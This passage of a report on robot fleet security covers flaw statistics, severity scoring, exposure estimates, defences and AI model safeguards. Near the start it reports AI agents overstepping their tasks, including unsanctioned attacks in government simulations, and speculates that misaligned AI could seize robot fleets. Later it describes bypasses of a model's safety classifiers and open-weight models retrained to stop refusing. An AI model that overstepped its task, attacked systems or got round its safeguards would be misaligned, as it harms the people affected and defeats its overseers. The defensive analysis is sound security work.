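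An insecure fleet makes this kind of accident easier. An agent working alone on Azdoufal's project could have reached the same strangers' vacuums and might have treated them as part of the task instead of reporting the flaw. Nobody has reported such a case with robots, but the DJI flaw alone would have made one possible.

The evidence on whether newer models behave better is mixed. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differ, and a model may well stay within bounds on everyday programming but not on a difficult security task. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned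 behaviour by its models from very low to low, because the recent incidents have made the company less certain.

A more distant concern is a misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users do not share. Robots could matter to such a system because software alone cannot lift, carry or repair anything. One breach of a badly secured fleet would give it thousands of moving machines and cameras. Lichtenberg raises a version of this concern by asking readers to imagine an AI agent controlling a whole community's home cameras as well as the 7,000 vacuums.

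The same article quotes a counterargument from Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum. He has written that today's humanoid robots "will not learn how to be dexterous" despite the billions that investors may spend on training them. Brooks was responding to Elon Musk's plans for humanoid labour, not writing about misaligned AI, and Lichtenberg notes that it is unclear whether the point applies to a robot under remote control. But clumsy robots would be of limited use to anyone who took them over. Most home robots can only mow or vacuum, their owners can switch them off, and they depend on people for repairs.

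Ordinary computers and online accounts are also far more plentiful than robots, and the agents in AISI's evaluation reached real people using nothing else. For now, a misaligned AI would probably gain little from a robot fleet that it could not get more easily elsewhere. That would change if robots took over work that people depend on, such as running warehouses or maintaining other machines, while fleets still had today's shared passwords and unchecked servers.

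## Estimating how many machines are exposed and what harm they could do

There is no reliable public count of attacks on robots, which would be the ideal starting point for judging how exposed a fleet is. The nearest substitute is a count of published flaws. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, released an open database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics reported the first results, which use data up to 16 November.

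| Records | Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,134 assessed | An attacker can use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 | 79.1% |
| All 1,134 assessed | An attacker must touch the hardware | 8 | 0.7% |
| 255 specific to robots | Attack works over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| 255 specific to robots | Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
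| 255 specific to robots | Possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 | 31.8% |

The last row is the group's own judgement of what could happen, not a count of proven attacks. VicOne, a security company that helped build the database, sells its services to robot makers and operators, according to The Robot Report. It therefore gains if the problem looks large, but the database is open, so sceptics can recount the records.

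Multiplying the percentages would correctly estimate how many flaws are remote, unfixed and dangerous only if the three properties were unrelated. Counting gives safer limits. Of the 255 records, 167 describe remote flaws that need no login and 128 describe flaws without a confirmed fix. Those counts add up to 295, so at least 40 records must have both properties. Anywhere from none to all 81 of the flaws with serious safety effects could also be remote.

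A maker may also have fixed a flaw without announcing it, so a missing confirmation doesn't prove that the flaw is still open. The same database has evidence of a fix for 90% of flaws in AI software. Part of the gap between AI software and robots may exist because many AI tools are open source, so anyone can see a fix, while robot firmware is usually closed.

### Why published flaws are a biased sample

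Each record describes one flaw, regardless of how many machines have it. The Shark flaw, which left at least 674,000 vacuums open to probing, would count once, as would a flaw in a robot with 50 owners. The 65.5% figure therefore does not mean that two-thirds of robots are open to attack.

Many flaws never enter any catalogue. The researchers in the three-robot study did not request CVE numbers for their 38 findings. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a 2019 discussion on the Open Robotics forum, a participant named Joe wrote that the US database had few robot entries because people had not submitted them. Researchers also prefer robots they can afford, so the records over-represent cheap products from a few brands.

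Catalogues can also overstate the problem. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software security company JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from one online code repository and found that an AI had invented 54 of them. The fake entries had still reached the US government's official database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10. An operator should check that a new entry names a real product version and that the maker or a known researcher vouches for it.

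Because of these biases, the number of known robot flaws is probably far below the true number. But the share of flaws that attackers can use remotely without a login may be overstated, because researchers look for such flaws first and have more reason to publish them than a minor bug that requires opening the robot.

Few published flaws lead to known attacks. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher who thinks that AI currently helps people find flaws more than it helps them exploit them. Radical Notion's automated tally, *openrobotics robot operating system Vulnerabilities*, lists 33 records for the Robot Operating System since 2020. Working attack code is public for 22 of them, but none is on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The lack of known attacks is less reassuring for robots than for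 office software, because intrusions into robots are more likely to go unnoticed.

### Scoring a flaw by the harm it could do

The CVSS base score leaves out injury, and the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) tries to correct this. Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, added a safety value *H* to the impact part of the CVSS formula:

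$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times [1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A) + 1.2H]$$

*H* is 0.35 if the flaw could harm people, 0.15 if it could harm only the surroundings, and 0 if it could harm neither or the effect is unknown. Possible harm to people therefore adds about 2.7 points to a score, and possible harm to only the surroundings adds about 1.2.

RVSS also changes the weight given to attacks that require touching the machine. CVSS gives them all a low weight of 0.2, which suits a server in a locked room. RVSS keeps 0.2 for a robot in an isolated factory cell but uses 0.4 for one in a hospital or warehouse and 0.62 for one in an airport, where any passer-by can touch it. It also raises the exploitability part of the score by up to 50% for old flaws, to penalise makers that leave them unrepaired.

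The team scored four flaws under both systems:

| Flaw | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorisation in small Robotis robots | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Command injection in the VGo telepresence robot | 8.8 | 10 |
| Memory error in a Universal Robots arm | 10 | 10 |
| A ROS 2 program that never quits after launch | 0 | 5.9 |

The Robotis score fell because most of those robots are toys or teaching aids that do not normally connect to the internet. That correction is sensible, but the VGo result is harder to defend. The team describes that robot as slow and unlikely to hurt anyone, yet small additions for the flaw's age and for possible damage to the surroundings raised its score to the maximum, the same as an industrial arm's. Yarbo's shared login, which already scores 9.8, would reach 10 with any safety value above zero. RVSS is therefore better at lowering inflated scores than at separating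 dangerous robots from very dangerous ones. The 5.9 for the ROS 2 bug is a worst-case score, based on the faulty program running on a robot that could hurt someone.

Version 4.0 of CVSS includes safety, but an operator can easily overlook it. SecurityWeek reported that FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, put safety values into two optional parts of the score. One part grades how badly a flaw could predictably injure someone, using categories from an international safety standard (Rapid7, 2023). As *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026) points out, this grade does not directly change the base score, which is the number most lists show. The other part covers the user's own surroundings, and only the operator can fill it in, because the maker cannot know whether a cart drives through an empty store at night or a children's ward at noon.

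CISA's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. An operator answers questions about whether the flaw is known to have been exploited, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how it would affect safety and the organisation's work. For a fleet, this is often more useful because it distinguishes between flaws that all score 9.8.

Surve and colleagues rate whole robots instead of individual flaws. They matched 39 known attacks against 35 defences and applied the result to three humanoids: Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit. The robots' security maturity scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. Buyers can use such scores to compare products but not to estimate the chance of a break-in, because the scores measure defences and not how often anyone attacks.

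### The chance that a flaw is open today

An operator can roughly estimate exposure from how often people find serious flaws in a robot and how long each flaw stays open. The time a flaw stays open, called the exposure window, runs from when an attacker could have found it to when it is fixed on a given machine.

Suppose people find *r* flaws a year, independently of one another, and each stays open for *T* days. On an average day, *rT*/365 flaws are then open. If discoveries arrive at random, the chance that at least one is open is

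$$P = 1 - e^{-rT/365}$$

The rates below are illustrative and do not describe any particular robot. Ninety days is a common period to allow for a repair, and is also the disclosure deadline in Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*.

| Flaws found per year (*r*) | Days open (*T*) | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 0.49 | 39% |
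| 8 | 90 | 1.97 | 86% |
| 8 | 20 | 0.44 | 35% |

Only the product of *r* and *T* matters. If AI agents, which already speed up discovery, quadrupled the number of flaws found, the maker and operator would have to cut the exposure window from 90 days to about 22 to keep that product the same. An operator has little influence over *r* after buying the robots, but can shorten *T* by installing fixes promptly.

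The 39% is the chance that the fleet is exposed on any given day. The chance that it is exposed at some point during a year is about 92%, assuming the same two flaws and 90 days. A report to a board should make clear which of the two figures it gives.

The formula also assumes that every flaw gets fixed, which is doubtful for robots. Suppose that makers never fix half of the two flaws found each year, roughly the share of robot records without a confirmed fix. After three years there will be an average of three permanent flaws, and the chance that at least one is open will be above 95%, however quickly the operator installs updates. This case is pessimistic, because some of the flaws without a confirmed fix have been fixed. But it shows why how many flaws a maker fixes can matter more than how quickly it fixes them.

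The calculation leaves out stolen logins, even though someone with an engineer's password can take over a fleet that has no open software flaws. Credential theft is the leading way to attack the systems that manage cloud services, cited by 67% of organisations that have suffered cloud attacks (Fortune (2026)).

Attackers don't exploit most open flaws. Poireault puts the share they exploit at 1% for flaws discovered by AI. At that rate, a fleet with eight new flaws a year would face an exploited one about once in 12 years. That estimate is probably too low for an attractive target, such as a hospital or a fleet of home cameras, and too high for a dozen carts in a closed warehouse. The 1% comes from software in general and includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

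### One supplier or two

Suppose that an operator splits a fleet evenly between two suppliers, each with a 39% chance of having an open flaw today. If the two are independent, the chance that some part of the fleet is exposed is

$$1 - (1 - 0.39)^2 \approx 63\%$$

and the chance that all of it is exposed is

$$0.39^2 \approx 15\%$$

On average, 39% of the machines are exposed whether the operator buys from one supplier or two. Buying from two makes small incidents more common and total ones rarer. A hospital that must keep delivering medicine may prefer two suppliers, because half its carts would usually keep running. An operator whose robots carry cameras in a confidential laboratory may be better off with a single well-secured supplier, because one exposed robot is enough to leak what happens there.

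The suppliers are not independent when they share something. Suppose both brands use the same cloud platform, which is exposed on 20% of days, and each supplier's total is still 39%.

| Arrangement | Some of the fleet exposed | All of the fleet exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 39% | 39% |
| Two independent suppliers | 63% | 15% |
| Two suppliers with a shared platform | 53% | 24% |

The shared platform removes more than a third of the protection against a total failure. Different models from one maker may offer even less protection. For example, a laboratory that bought a Unitree Go2 and a G1 to spread its risk would have gained no protection against UniPwn, which affected both.

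Robots from separate suppliers can also be exposed through a shared network. If both brands join the same Wi-Fi, an intruder who takes over one robot can attack the other from inside. Having two suppliers also means handling two sets of advisories and updates. If the extra work lengthened the exposure window from 90 to 120 days, the chance that a given supplier's robots are exposed would rise from 39% to 48%, and the chance that the whole fleet is exposed would rise from 15% to 23%. That is still lower than the 39% chance with a single supplier, but the benefit shrinks quickly if nobody has time for the updates.

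### Harm that needs little or no movement

Spying is the harm with the strongest evidence. Strangers watched and shouted at families through Ecovacs vacuums, and researchers read conversations from the Eiliko toys and accessed the camera on a Shark vacuum. Even a robot with a weak battery or a clumsy arm can be used to spy. A robot that looks switched off on its dock may still have power for its microphone, and its owner may never find out.

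Entry to the owner's network is less well demonstrated, although the Yarbo and Go1 flaws both offered a way in. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), an entry in an incident database, counts the exposure of cameras, locations and passwords as actual harm but network intrusion only as potential harm. How much an intruder gains depends on what else is on the network, which may be a laptop and a printer in a home or every other machine in a factory with a flat network.

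An attacker needs very little skill to stop operations, because making the robots stand still doesn't require understanding how they steer. A working safety system can even help the attacker if outsiders can trigger its emergency stop, as on the Vision 60. Even without an attack, the operator may have to stop the fleet because a serious flaw has no fix yet. Recorded Future therefore advises companies to plan how to keep working if they must take a whole fleet offline. Such a plan could be as simple as knowing which staff would push the trolleys.

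An attacker could use the other harms to extort money. In a 2018 demonstration, ransomware disabled humanoid robots (IOActive, 2026), and researchers have since built ransomware for industrial robots. An owner would pay only if paying cost less than reinstalling the software or buying a new robot, which makes a cheap vacuum cleaner a poor target. But someone who controlled a whole fleet could send a single demand to the maker, which would face thousands of angry customers at once. An attacker could also demand money over stolen recordings, which the owner cannot get back by resetting the robot.

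### Injury

The evidence that a hijacked robot could injure someone comes from tests. The Yarbo mower, with its blades off, rolled onto a journalist who had agreed to lie in its path. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a hacked humanoid stabbed a stand-in for a human hand. Both tests show that an attacker's command can cause a dangerous movement, but they are little evidence of how often a person would be hurt, since the testers chose where the target would be.

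Incident databases can blur this difference. The OECD entry on the Yarbo case lists physical injury among the harms, but its text, partly written by AI, mentions only danger. The entry also places the researcher in the mower's path, but the person there was the journalist, and the researcher was in Germany. Counts of robot injuries based on such entries need to be checked against the original reports.

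Several physical limits make injury less likely than a severity score suggests.

| Limit | What it helps prevent | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Long attacks and long journeys | The robot recharges itself, or the harm takes only seconds |
| Weight and strength | Serious injury from most toys and vacuums | Mowers, industrial arms and large humanoids |
| Reach | Movement through closed doors or between buildings | The victim is already next to the robot |
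| Supervision | Attacks that go on after someone notices | At night, or when many robots move at once |
| Physical stop button | Further movement | Software can override it, or nobody can reach it safely |

A humanoid's clumsiness also gives people some protection. AFP's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026) reports that Chinese makers present their humanoids as able to greet visitors, serve coffee and give tours. An intruder trying to make such a robot carry out a long plan, such as finding a particular person in an office, would face the same difficulties as its maker. Striking someone once takes much less dexterity. A heavy robot can also endanger people without targeting anyone, by falling on a child or blocking a fire exit.

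Supervision works best when only one robot misbehaves at a time. A worker who sees a cart behaving strangely can press its stop button, but two workers cannot reach 40 carts that start moving together. An engineer who assesses each machine separately can therefore overestimate how well supervision protects against the compromise of a whole fleet.

The stop button protects against an intruder only if it cuts power to the motors without relying on software the intruder can change. On older MiR carts, an intruder could disable it with a default password. A buyer can learn much about a robot's stop button by reading the wiring diagram, or by asking the maker to press the button while an engineer with full access tries to restart the motors.

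Software protections against collisions deserve less trust than such a button. Some humanoids have a safety filter, a program that alters a planned movement if it would bring the robot too close to a person or object. Makers can support these filters with mathematical guarantees, but *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the guarantees hold only when the filter's settings suit the task and the surroundings, and that no general method exists for finding those settings. In the paper's tests, a real Unitree G1 collided while carrying out tasks. A filter tuned in the maker's laboratory may therefore fail in a crowded kitchen.

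The US research institute RAND expects robots to bring more benefit than risk in most settings, and thinks that existing good practice could reduce the risk "if properly applied". The public record gives reason to doubt that it will be, since many makers have left out even a login. RAND is more concerned about a future in which very capable AI is combined with agile, dexterous robots that have powerful computers on board, and it raises the possibility that a single software update could put millions of them under hostile control. Humanoids are not yet that numerous. Robot vacuums may be, but they can't open doors or pick up knives if hijacked.

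## Choosing defences

Defences are best prioritised by how many robots one intruder could reach without them. A single check on a maker's server can cut that number from a million to one, while better security on an individual robot hardly changes it. Makers can therefore reduce the risk to whole fleets far more than operators can, and an operator's most effective decision is often which robot to buy.

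### What makers should build first

Makers should start by having the server check, for every request, that the sender owns the robot. Without this check, about 674,000 Shark vacuums responded to a stranger's probe, and about 7,000 DJI vacuums gave a stranger an owner's access. Adding the check on the server protects the whole fleet without updating any robot.

The check works only if every robot has a different key. Otherwise the server can't tell which robot is sending a request. Suppose a thief extracts the key from one robot in a fleet of 10,000. The number of robots the thief can then reach depends on both protections:

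| | Server checks ownership | Server doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Different key for each robot | 1 | 10,000 |
| One key for all robots | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Keys also have to be unpredictable, and the root passwords on Ecovacs robots were not. In May 2026 Yarbo said it was testing a system that derives each robot's password from the robot's identity. This is safe if the calculation also uses a secret that never leaves Yarbo's servers. Without that secret, anyone who learned the formula could work out every password from the serial numbers.

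A maker can limit the damage from a failed check by dividing the fleet. The stolen Shark certificate worked only within one of Amazon's cloud regions, which are isolated from each other. If a maker split a million robots among ten separate message brokers, the same mistake would expose about 100,000 robots per stolen certificate, although a thief who took a certificate from one robot in each group could still reach the whole fleet.

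Remote support comes next because it often gives root access to every robot. It should stay off until an owner switches it on for a particular fault, then switch itself off afterwards. Yarbo has promised a log of who connected, why, when and under which work order. Signed and staged updates are just as urgent, since the update channel also reaches every robot with full privileges.

Authenticated setup protects against nearby attackers. A robot could accept a new owner only after someone presses a button on it or scans a code inside its battery cover, and could turn off its setup radio a few minutes later. An attacker would then have to touch the robot, and an infected robot could not pass the attack on by radio alone. Makers should get this right before they sell the robots, because fixing a mistake in the setup software requires new firmware on every robot.

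Stop and speed limits that software cannot override don't reduce an intruder's reach at all, but they do reduce the harm. A moving robot's energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. Sabouri calculates that a 50 kg robot dog at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules, about as much as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. At 1 metre per second it carries only 25 joules. The limit has to sit in a separate controller that accepts no changes over the network. It also slows the robot's ordinary work, and it does nothing about blades or cameras.

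### What operators can add

An operator can't repair a maker's server but can limit how long the robots are connected to it. Carts that take orders from a server in the same building may need no outside connection most of the time. A firewall could let them contact only the maker's update service, for two hours a week. Strangers on the internet could then reach them only about 1% of the time, although an automated attack can wait for those hours. The operator can also restrict cloud access by letting only a few staff accounts move robots and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

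Putting the robots on a separate network keeps an intruder from moving between them and the office network. The separate network should have its own Wi-Fi password, since an intruder may be able to read the one saved on a robot. Robots on this network may still be able to attack each other. Many routers can block traffic between devices on the same Wi-Fi, but blocking it can stop robots from working together if they coordinate directly.

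Switching off a robot's setup radios prevents radio attacks from a passer-by or another robot. If the maker provides no way to switch them off, as with Bluetooth on most Unitree robots, the operator can only control who and what comes near the robot.

A rehearsed plan for halting the fleet limits an attack that has already started. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) warns that a system-wide halt on a compromised robot would be prone to problems. A wheeled cart can simply lose power, although it may then block a fire exit. A legged robot balances constantly and falls over if its motors lose power. A drone has to land. The plan should therefore name a safe stop for each type of machine and a way to trigger it when the intruder controls the fleet server.

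Restoring the fleet takes longer than halting it. A factory reset may not be enough, since Yarbo's hidden channel survived one. Staff should save the logs, reinstall firmware from a trusted copy, change every password and key the robots held, and then reconnect the robots, one at a time at first. If they reconnect robots with the old passwords, the intruder can return within minutes. Yarbo tells owners to allow about 30 minutes for an update. At that rate, a technician who restores 40 carts two at a time needs about ten hours.

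Logs help staff work out which robots an intruder accessed. They belong on another computer, because someone with root access to a robot can delete its records. Operators also need an inventory of which firmware each robot runs. An inventory doesn't remove any exposure by itself, but operators can't apply the other defences properly without one.

### Which failures each defence would have stopped

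The table lists the makers' defences first and then the operators', each in order of how much fleet-scale exposure they remove.

| Defence | Would have prevented or contained | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Maker: ownership check on every request | Shark, DJI Romo, the cloud step in UniBLEed | UniPwn, which used no server |
| Maker: different key for every robot | The shared logins at Yarbo and Hookii; reuse of UniPwn's key on other robots | Shark, whose robots already had separate certificates |
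| Maker: no standing remote access | Unitree Go1's hidden service, Yarbo's support channel | Yarbo's shared broker login |
| Maker: authenticated setup | UniPwn between robots, the Ecovacs attacks over Bluetooth | Any fault in the maker's cloud |
| Maker: stop and speed limits outside software | Makris driving a mower onto a journalist | Spying through Eiliko toys and Ecovacs vacuums |
| Operator: limited cloud access | Yarbo and Shark takeovers, while the robots were offline | Attacks by radio; theft of data already in the cloud |
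| Operator: separate network | Intruders reaching Universal Robots arms, MiR carts or Aethon servers from an office | The Yarbo takeover of a mower on a guest network |
| Operator: setup radios off | UniPwn and the Bluetooth route in UniBLEed | The route in UniBLEed that uses the local network |
| Operator: rehearsed halt and restore | Repeated use of the Ecovacs vacuum in Minnesota | Silent reading of conversations |
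| Operator: logs kept elsewhere | Unexplained traffic, such as the G1's reports to outside servers | Intrusions that touch only the maker's servers |
| Operator: inventory | Old MiR carts that still had a default safety password | Flaws nobody has published |

The defences work much better together, since defences in other rows would have stopped several of the failures in the right-hand column. A different key for each robot would not by itself have protected Shark's customers, but without those keys SharkNinja could not have repaired the flaw just by changing permissions on its server.

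An ownership check may not protect someone who buys a second-hand robot. The Hacker News reported in August that a G1 owner could still recover their own robot's key after Unitree's fix. That doesn't endanger other people's robots, but a seller could keep the key unless it changes with the sale.

### What the defences cost

The ownership check probably gives the most protection for its cost, although it complicates resale. If the previous owner forgets to release a robot, the server will refuse the new owner, so the maker needs a support desk that can settle disputes without giving thieves control of stolen robots. Separate keys require a record of each machine from the factory onwards, and a repair shop that replaces a main board has to register the new one.

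Losing remote support is more disruptive, because a technician who could have restarted a stuck program in five minutes may have to drive to the site. Requiring the owner to approve remote access is a reasonable compromise, but only if someone is there to approve it. A hospital that runs carts at night may want to authorise a few named technicians in advance, with credentials that expire at the end of each shift.

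Cutting cloud access delays urgent patches, which matters more for radio flaws than for flaws exploited over the internet. An offline robot with old firmware is safe from strangers on the internet until it reconnects, but someone nearby can still exploit a Bluetooth flaw. An operator who keeps robots offline should therefore connect them as soon as the maker publishes a fix for a radio flaw, rather than waiting for the weekly slot.

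### Detecting an intruder on the robot

*Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (2018), a method for assessing robot security, recommends monitoring a robot's internal network because small computers and strict timing requirements often make stronger controls difficult there. It also says that whether the system acts on suspicious activity or only reports it should depend on how harmful false alarms would be.

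If each of 40 carts raises a false alarm every 100 days, the operator gets 146 a year. If each alarm stops the whole fleet for 20 minutes, the operator loses about 49 hours of service a year. With one real intrusion every ten years, only about one alarm in 1,460 would be genuine, and staff would soon ignore them. Stopping only the suspicious cart loses much less service, but a full stop makes more sense when several carts misbehave at once.

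Some attacks are easier to detect from the server than from the robot. Azdoufal's program received about 185 messages a second from DJI vacuums in thousands of homes. No ordinary customer receives messages from that many vacuums, so a simple limit on the number of robots per account would have caught it. Each vacuum was connected to DJI's real server and had nothing unusual to detect.

Detection on the robot is more useful when the robot's behaviour changes. It should trigger an alert when the camera starts without a session in the owner's app, or when a new program has root access. Sabouri's survey rates protections for a robot dog's communications at 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale of readiness for real use. Defences for the robot's perception and its operator's interface reach only 3 to 5. Operators should secure communications before paying for the other defences.

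### The Robot Immune System

The best-documented product of this kind is Alias Robotics' Robot Immune System (RIS), which runs on the robot itself. *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) announced it as an intrusion detection system for Universal Robots arms. It now combines a firewall that adapts to traffic, stricter system settings and a record of events for later investigation. The newest version adds an AI agent that watches for attacks and responds to them.

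In *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020), a team attacked a simulated factory network to test its defences. RIS protected the robots it ran on from direct attacks, but the team hijacked two of them by taking over the control stations that gave them orders. Protection on a robot does little against false orders from a computer it is set up to obey. The team failed to compromise a third protected robot, but easily compromised an unprotected one and used it as a base for further attacks.

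RIS's makers now call its older design insufficient. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argued in March 2026 that static rules cannot keep up with AI attackers that combine weaknesses in radio links, cloud services and update channels. A rule covers only the patterns its author thought of, and an agent can try many others. Besides putting defensive agents on the robots, they proposed that robots share warnings, so that an attack on one alerts the rest of the fleet.

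The March paper tested none of this. In July, *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reported tests of the new RIS on two robots against an attacking AI agent.

| Robot | Attack objectives achieved without RIS | With RIS | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 79% | 14% | Under 8 seconds |
| Hookii mower | 75% | 8% | Under 12 seconds |

With RIS running, the attacker never gained root access to the G1 or control of the mower's safety functions. The defending agent replaced keys and closed an exposed service, so the tests cover detection and simple repairs, but not agents that write new code to fix a flaw or robots that warn each other.

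The results are promising but weak evidence that the AI agent itself helps. Alias Robotics tested its own product, and the paper calls the timings illustrative and doesn't give the number of runs in its account of the tests. More importantly, it compares an undefended robot with one that has the full package, but doesn't include one with only the firewall and stricter settings. On the Hookii mower, the attacker got in through a service that required no login, which an ordinary firewall rule could have blocked. It would be useful for an outside laboratory to run the same attacks with the AI agent switched off.

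The paper also attributes 38 flaws to the Hookii mower, though the March study found 9 in the mower and 38 in three robots combined. It says that the protected machines kept operating, but its results table shows that the mower halted. Halting is safe for a mower, but it would let an attacker stop a fleet by provoking false alarms.

Mayoral-Vilches cites 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computers. The defenders repaired 54.3% of the flaws, and the attackers gained a first foothold in 28.3% of cases, but these percentages measure different things. When the defenders also had to keep services running and stop every intrusion, their lead was no longer statistically significant. In another experiment, attackers facing defending agents succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time, depending on the setup, which is too wide a range for an operator to rely on.

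Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that people still supervise these defenders and that the agent gives attackers another target. For now, an operator could reasonably try such a product on a few robots, letting the agent raise alerts and isolate a single machine but not change firmware. The product would not make up for a poorly checked server. For example, RIS on one Hookii mower could not have stopped someone from using the shared login to command the other 266.

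### Testing with AI before the sale

AI-assisted testing before sale has better evidence behind it, because anyone with the robot can check a reported flaw. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues backed most of their findings with working demonstrations. Mistakes also do less harm at this stage, when a false alarm wastes an engineer's hour in the laboratory instead of delaying medicine on a hospital cart.

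AI models are also getting better at finding the type of mistake that exposed Shark and DJI, a missing ownership check. This is a logic bug, meaning that the software does the wrong thing without crashing, and older automated tools struggle to find such bugs. Modern Robotics reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known logic bugs in December 2026 when researchers simply pointed them at the code. The models also found new flaws in the Linux kernel and in an open-source design for a security chip. But they missed 10 of the known bugs, so a maker should not treat a clean result as proof of safety.

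The test has to include the cloud service and the app, and the maker should repeat it before each release. *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension*, from The Robot Report, describes a tool that simulates how hijacked commands or manipulated images would change a robot's behaviour. The tool can help engineers choose speed limits and safe stops, but it won't find a missing check on the maker's real server.

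Finding a flaw early can also save money. DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 for finding a flaw in vacuums that were already in people's homes, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026).

### Safeguards on the AI models

AI developers can also make their models less useful to attackers. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and some add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous ones. Anthropic uses both on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and sends flagged requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, is available only to vetted defenders and operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News (2026).

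SC Media describes the classifier as a two-stage system, in which a first check looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity and a second classifier decides about anything suspicious. SecurityWeek reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass, which would unlock many kinds of harmful behaviour, and found none. Amazon researchers found a narrower bypass. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, but that making any model fully immune is probably impossible.

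These safeguards also hinder defenders. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and a search for security flaws can look the same whether a mower's maker or a thief requests it. The maker's engineer may then get help from the weaker model instead. Restricted access can also end suddenly. After the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and Mythos returned only for a set of US organisations after an approval on 26 June. A small robot maker, especially one outside the United States, should not build its testing around a single restricted model.

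Open-weight models limit the value of these safeguards, because users can run them without a classifier and retrain them to stop refusing. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, carried out attacks in government tests without being retrained. TechInformed reports that the British and US agencies that ran the tests judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". It needed initial access to the network and someone to direct it.

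Removing attack material from training is harder to undo, because the model never learns it. Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the 33% scored by the model it replaced. Much of the remaining hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which a developer can hardly remove from a model it sells to programmers. A determined user could also train the model on the missing material.

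The safeguards on the strongest models probably protect well-defended targets most, because only those models can attack them. Most published robot flaws take far less skill to exploit. When Anthropic tested the flaws from Amazon's bypass, several weaker models could find them too. Restricting the best models therefore does little to protect a fleet whose robots share a password, and its operator should plan as if attackers already have a capable agent.

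### An order of work for a small budget

An operator with little money should begin with work that costs only staff time:

1. List every robot with its model, firmware version, radios, accounts and network. For 40 robots this may take an afternoon, and it often turns up a machine that everyone had forgotten.
2. Install the fixes that are already available, change default passwords and delete the accounts of people who have left. Start with the fleet server if there is one, since it controls the most machines.
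3. Switch off whatever nobody uses, such as setup radios, remote support and remote control services.
4. Move the robots to a separate network with its own password, and block connections from outside. A guest network is enough for a small site, but check for built-in mobile modems, which bypass it. Hookii gives owners no documented way to switch theirs off.
5. Practise stopping all the robots, then restore one completely and time it. Write down who may order a halt at night.
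6. Save the firewall's logs for at least a month and look through them weekly for unfamiliar destinations or large uploads.

If money becomes available later, an independent test of the fleet server is a better first purchase than monitoring software for every robot. An operator whose robots depend entirely on the maker's cloud can't order such a test without the maker's permission, so it should ask for the latest test report before buying more robots from that maker.

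## Handling a reported flaw, from disclosure to patch

An operator can limit the damage a flaw does, but usually only the maker can repair it. The process often starts when an outside researcher reports the flaw. A careful maker then confirms the report, changes its servers to limit the harm, fixes the firmware, tells owners, publishes the details and counts the machines that have updated.

### Receiving and confirming a report

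A researcher who finds a flaw needs somewhere to report it and someone who will respond. UBTECH, a Chinese humanoid maker, promises in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to acknowledge a report and assign it a tracking number within five working days, and aims to fix the flaw within 90 days. AGIBOT, one of the two largest humanoid makers, released its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* on 4 September 2026. Yarbo's policy took effect on 9 May 2026, two days after Andreas Makris published his findings on its mowers.

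The terms of a disclosure policy matter as much as the reporting address. Under Yarbo's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), the company won't sue researchers who follow its rules. But they may not reveal an unpatched flaw without written approval, and Yarbo has no deadline for fixing it. The policy also excludes discontinued products and any test that involves taking a robot apart. Researchers often have to open a robot to study it, so the policy would leave much useful work unprotected. A fairer policy would let researchers publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days.

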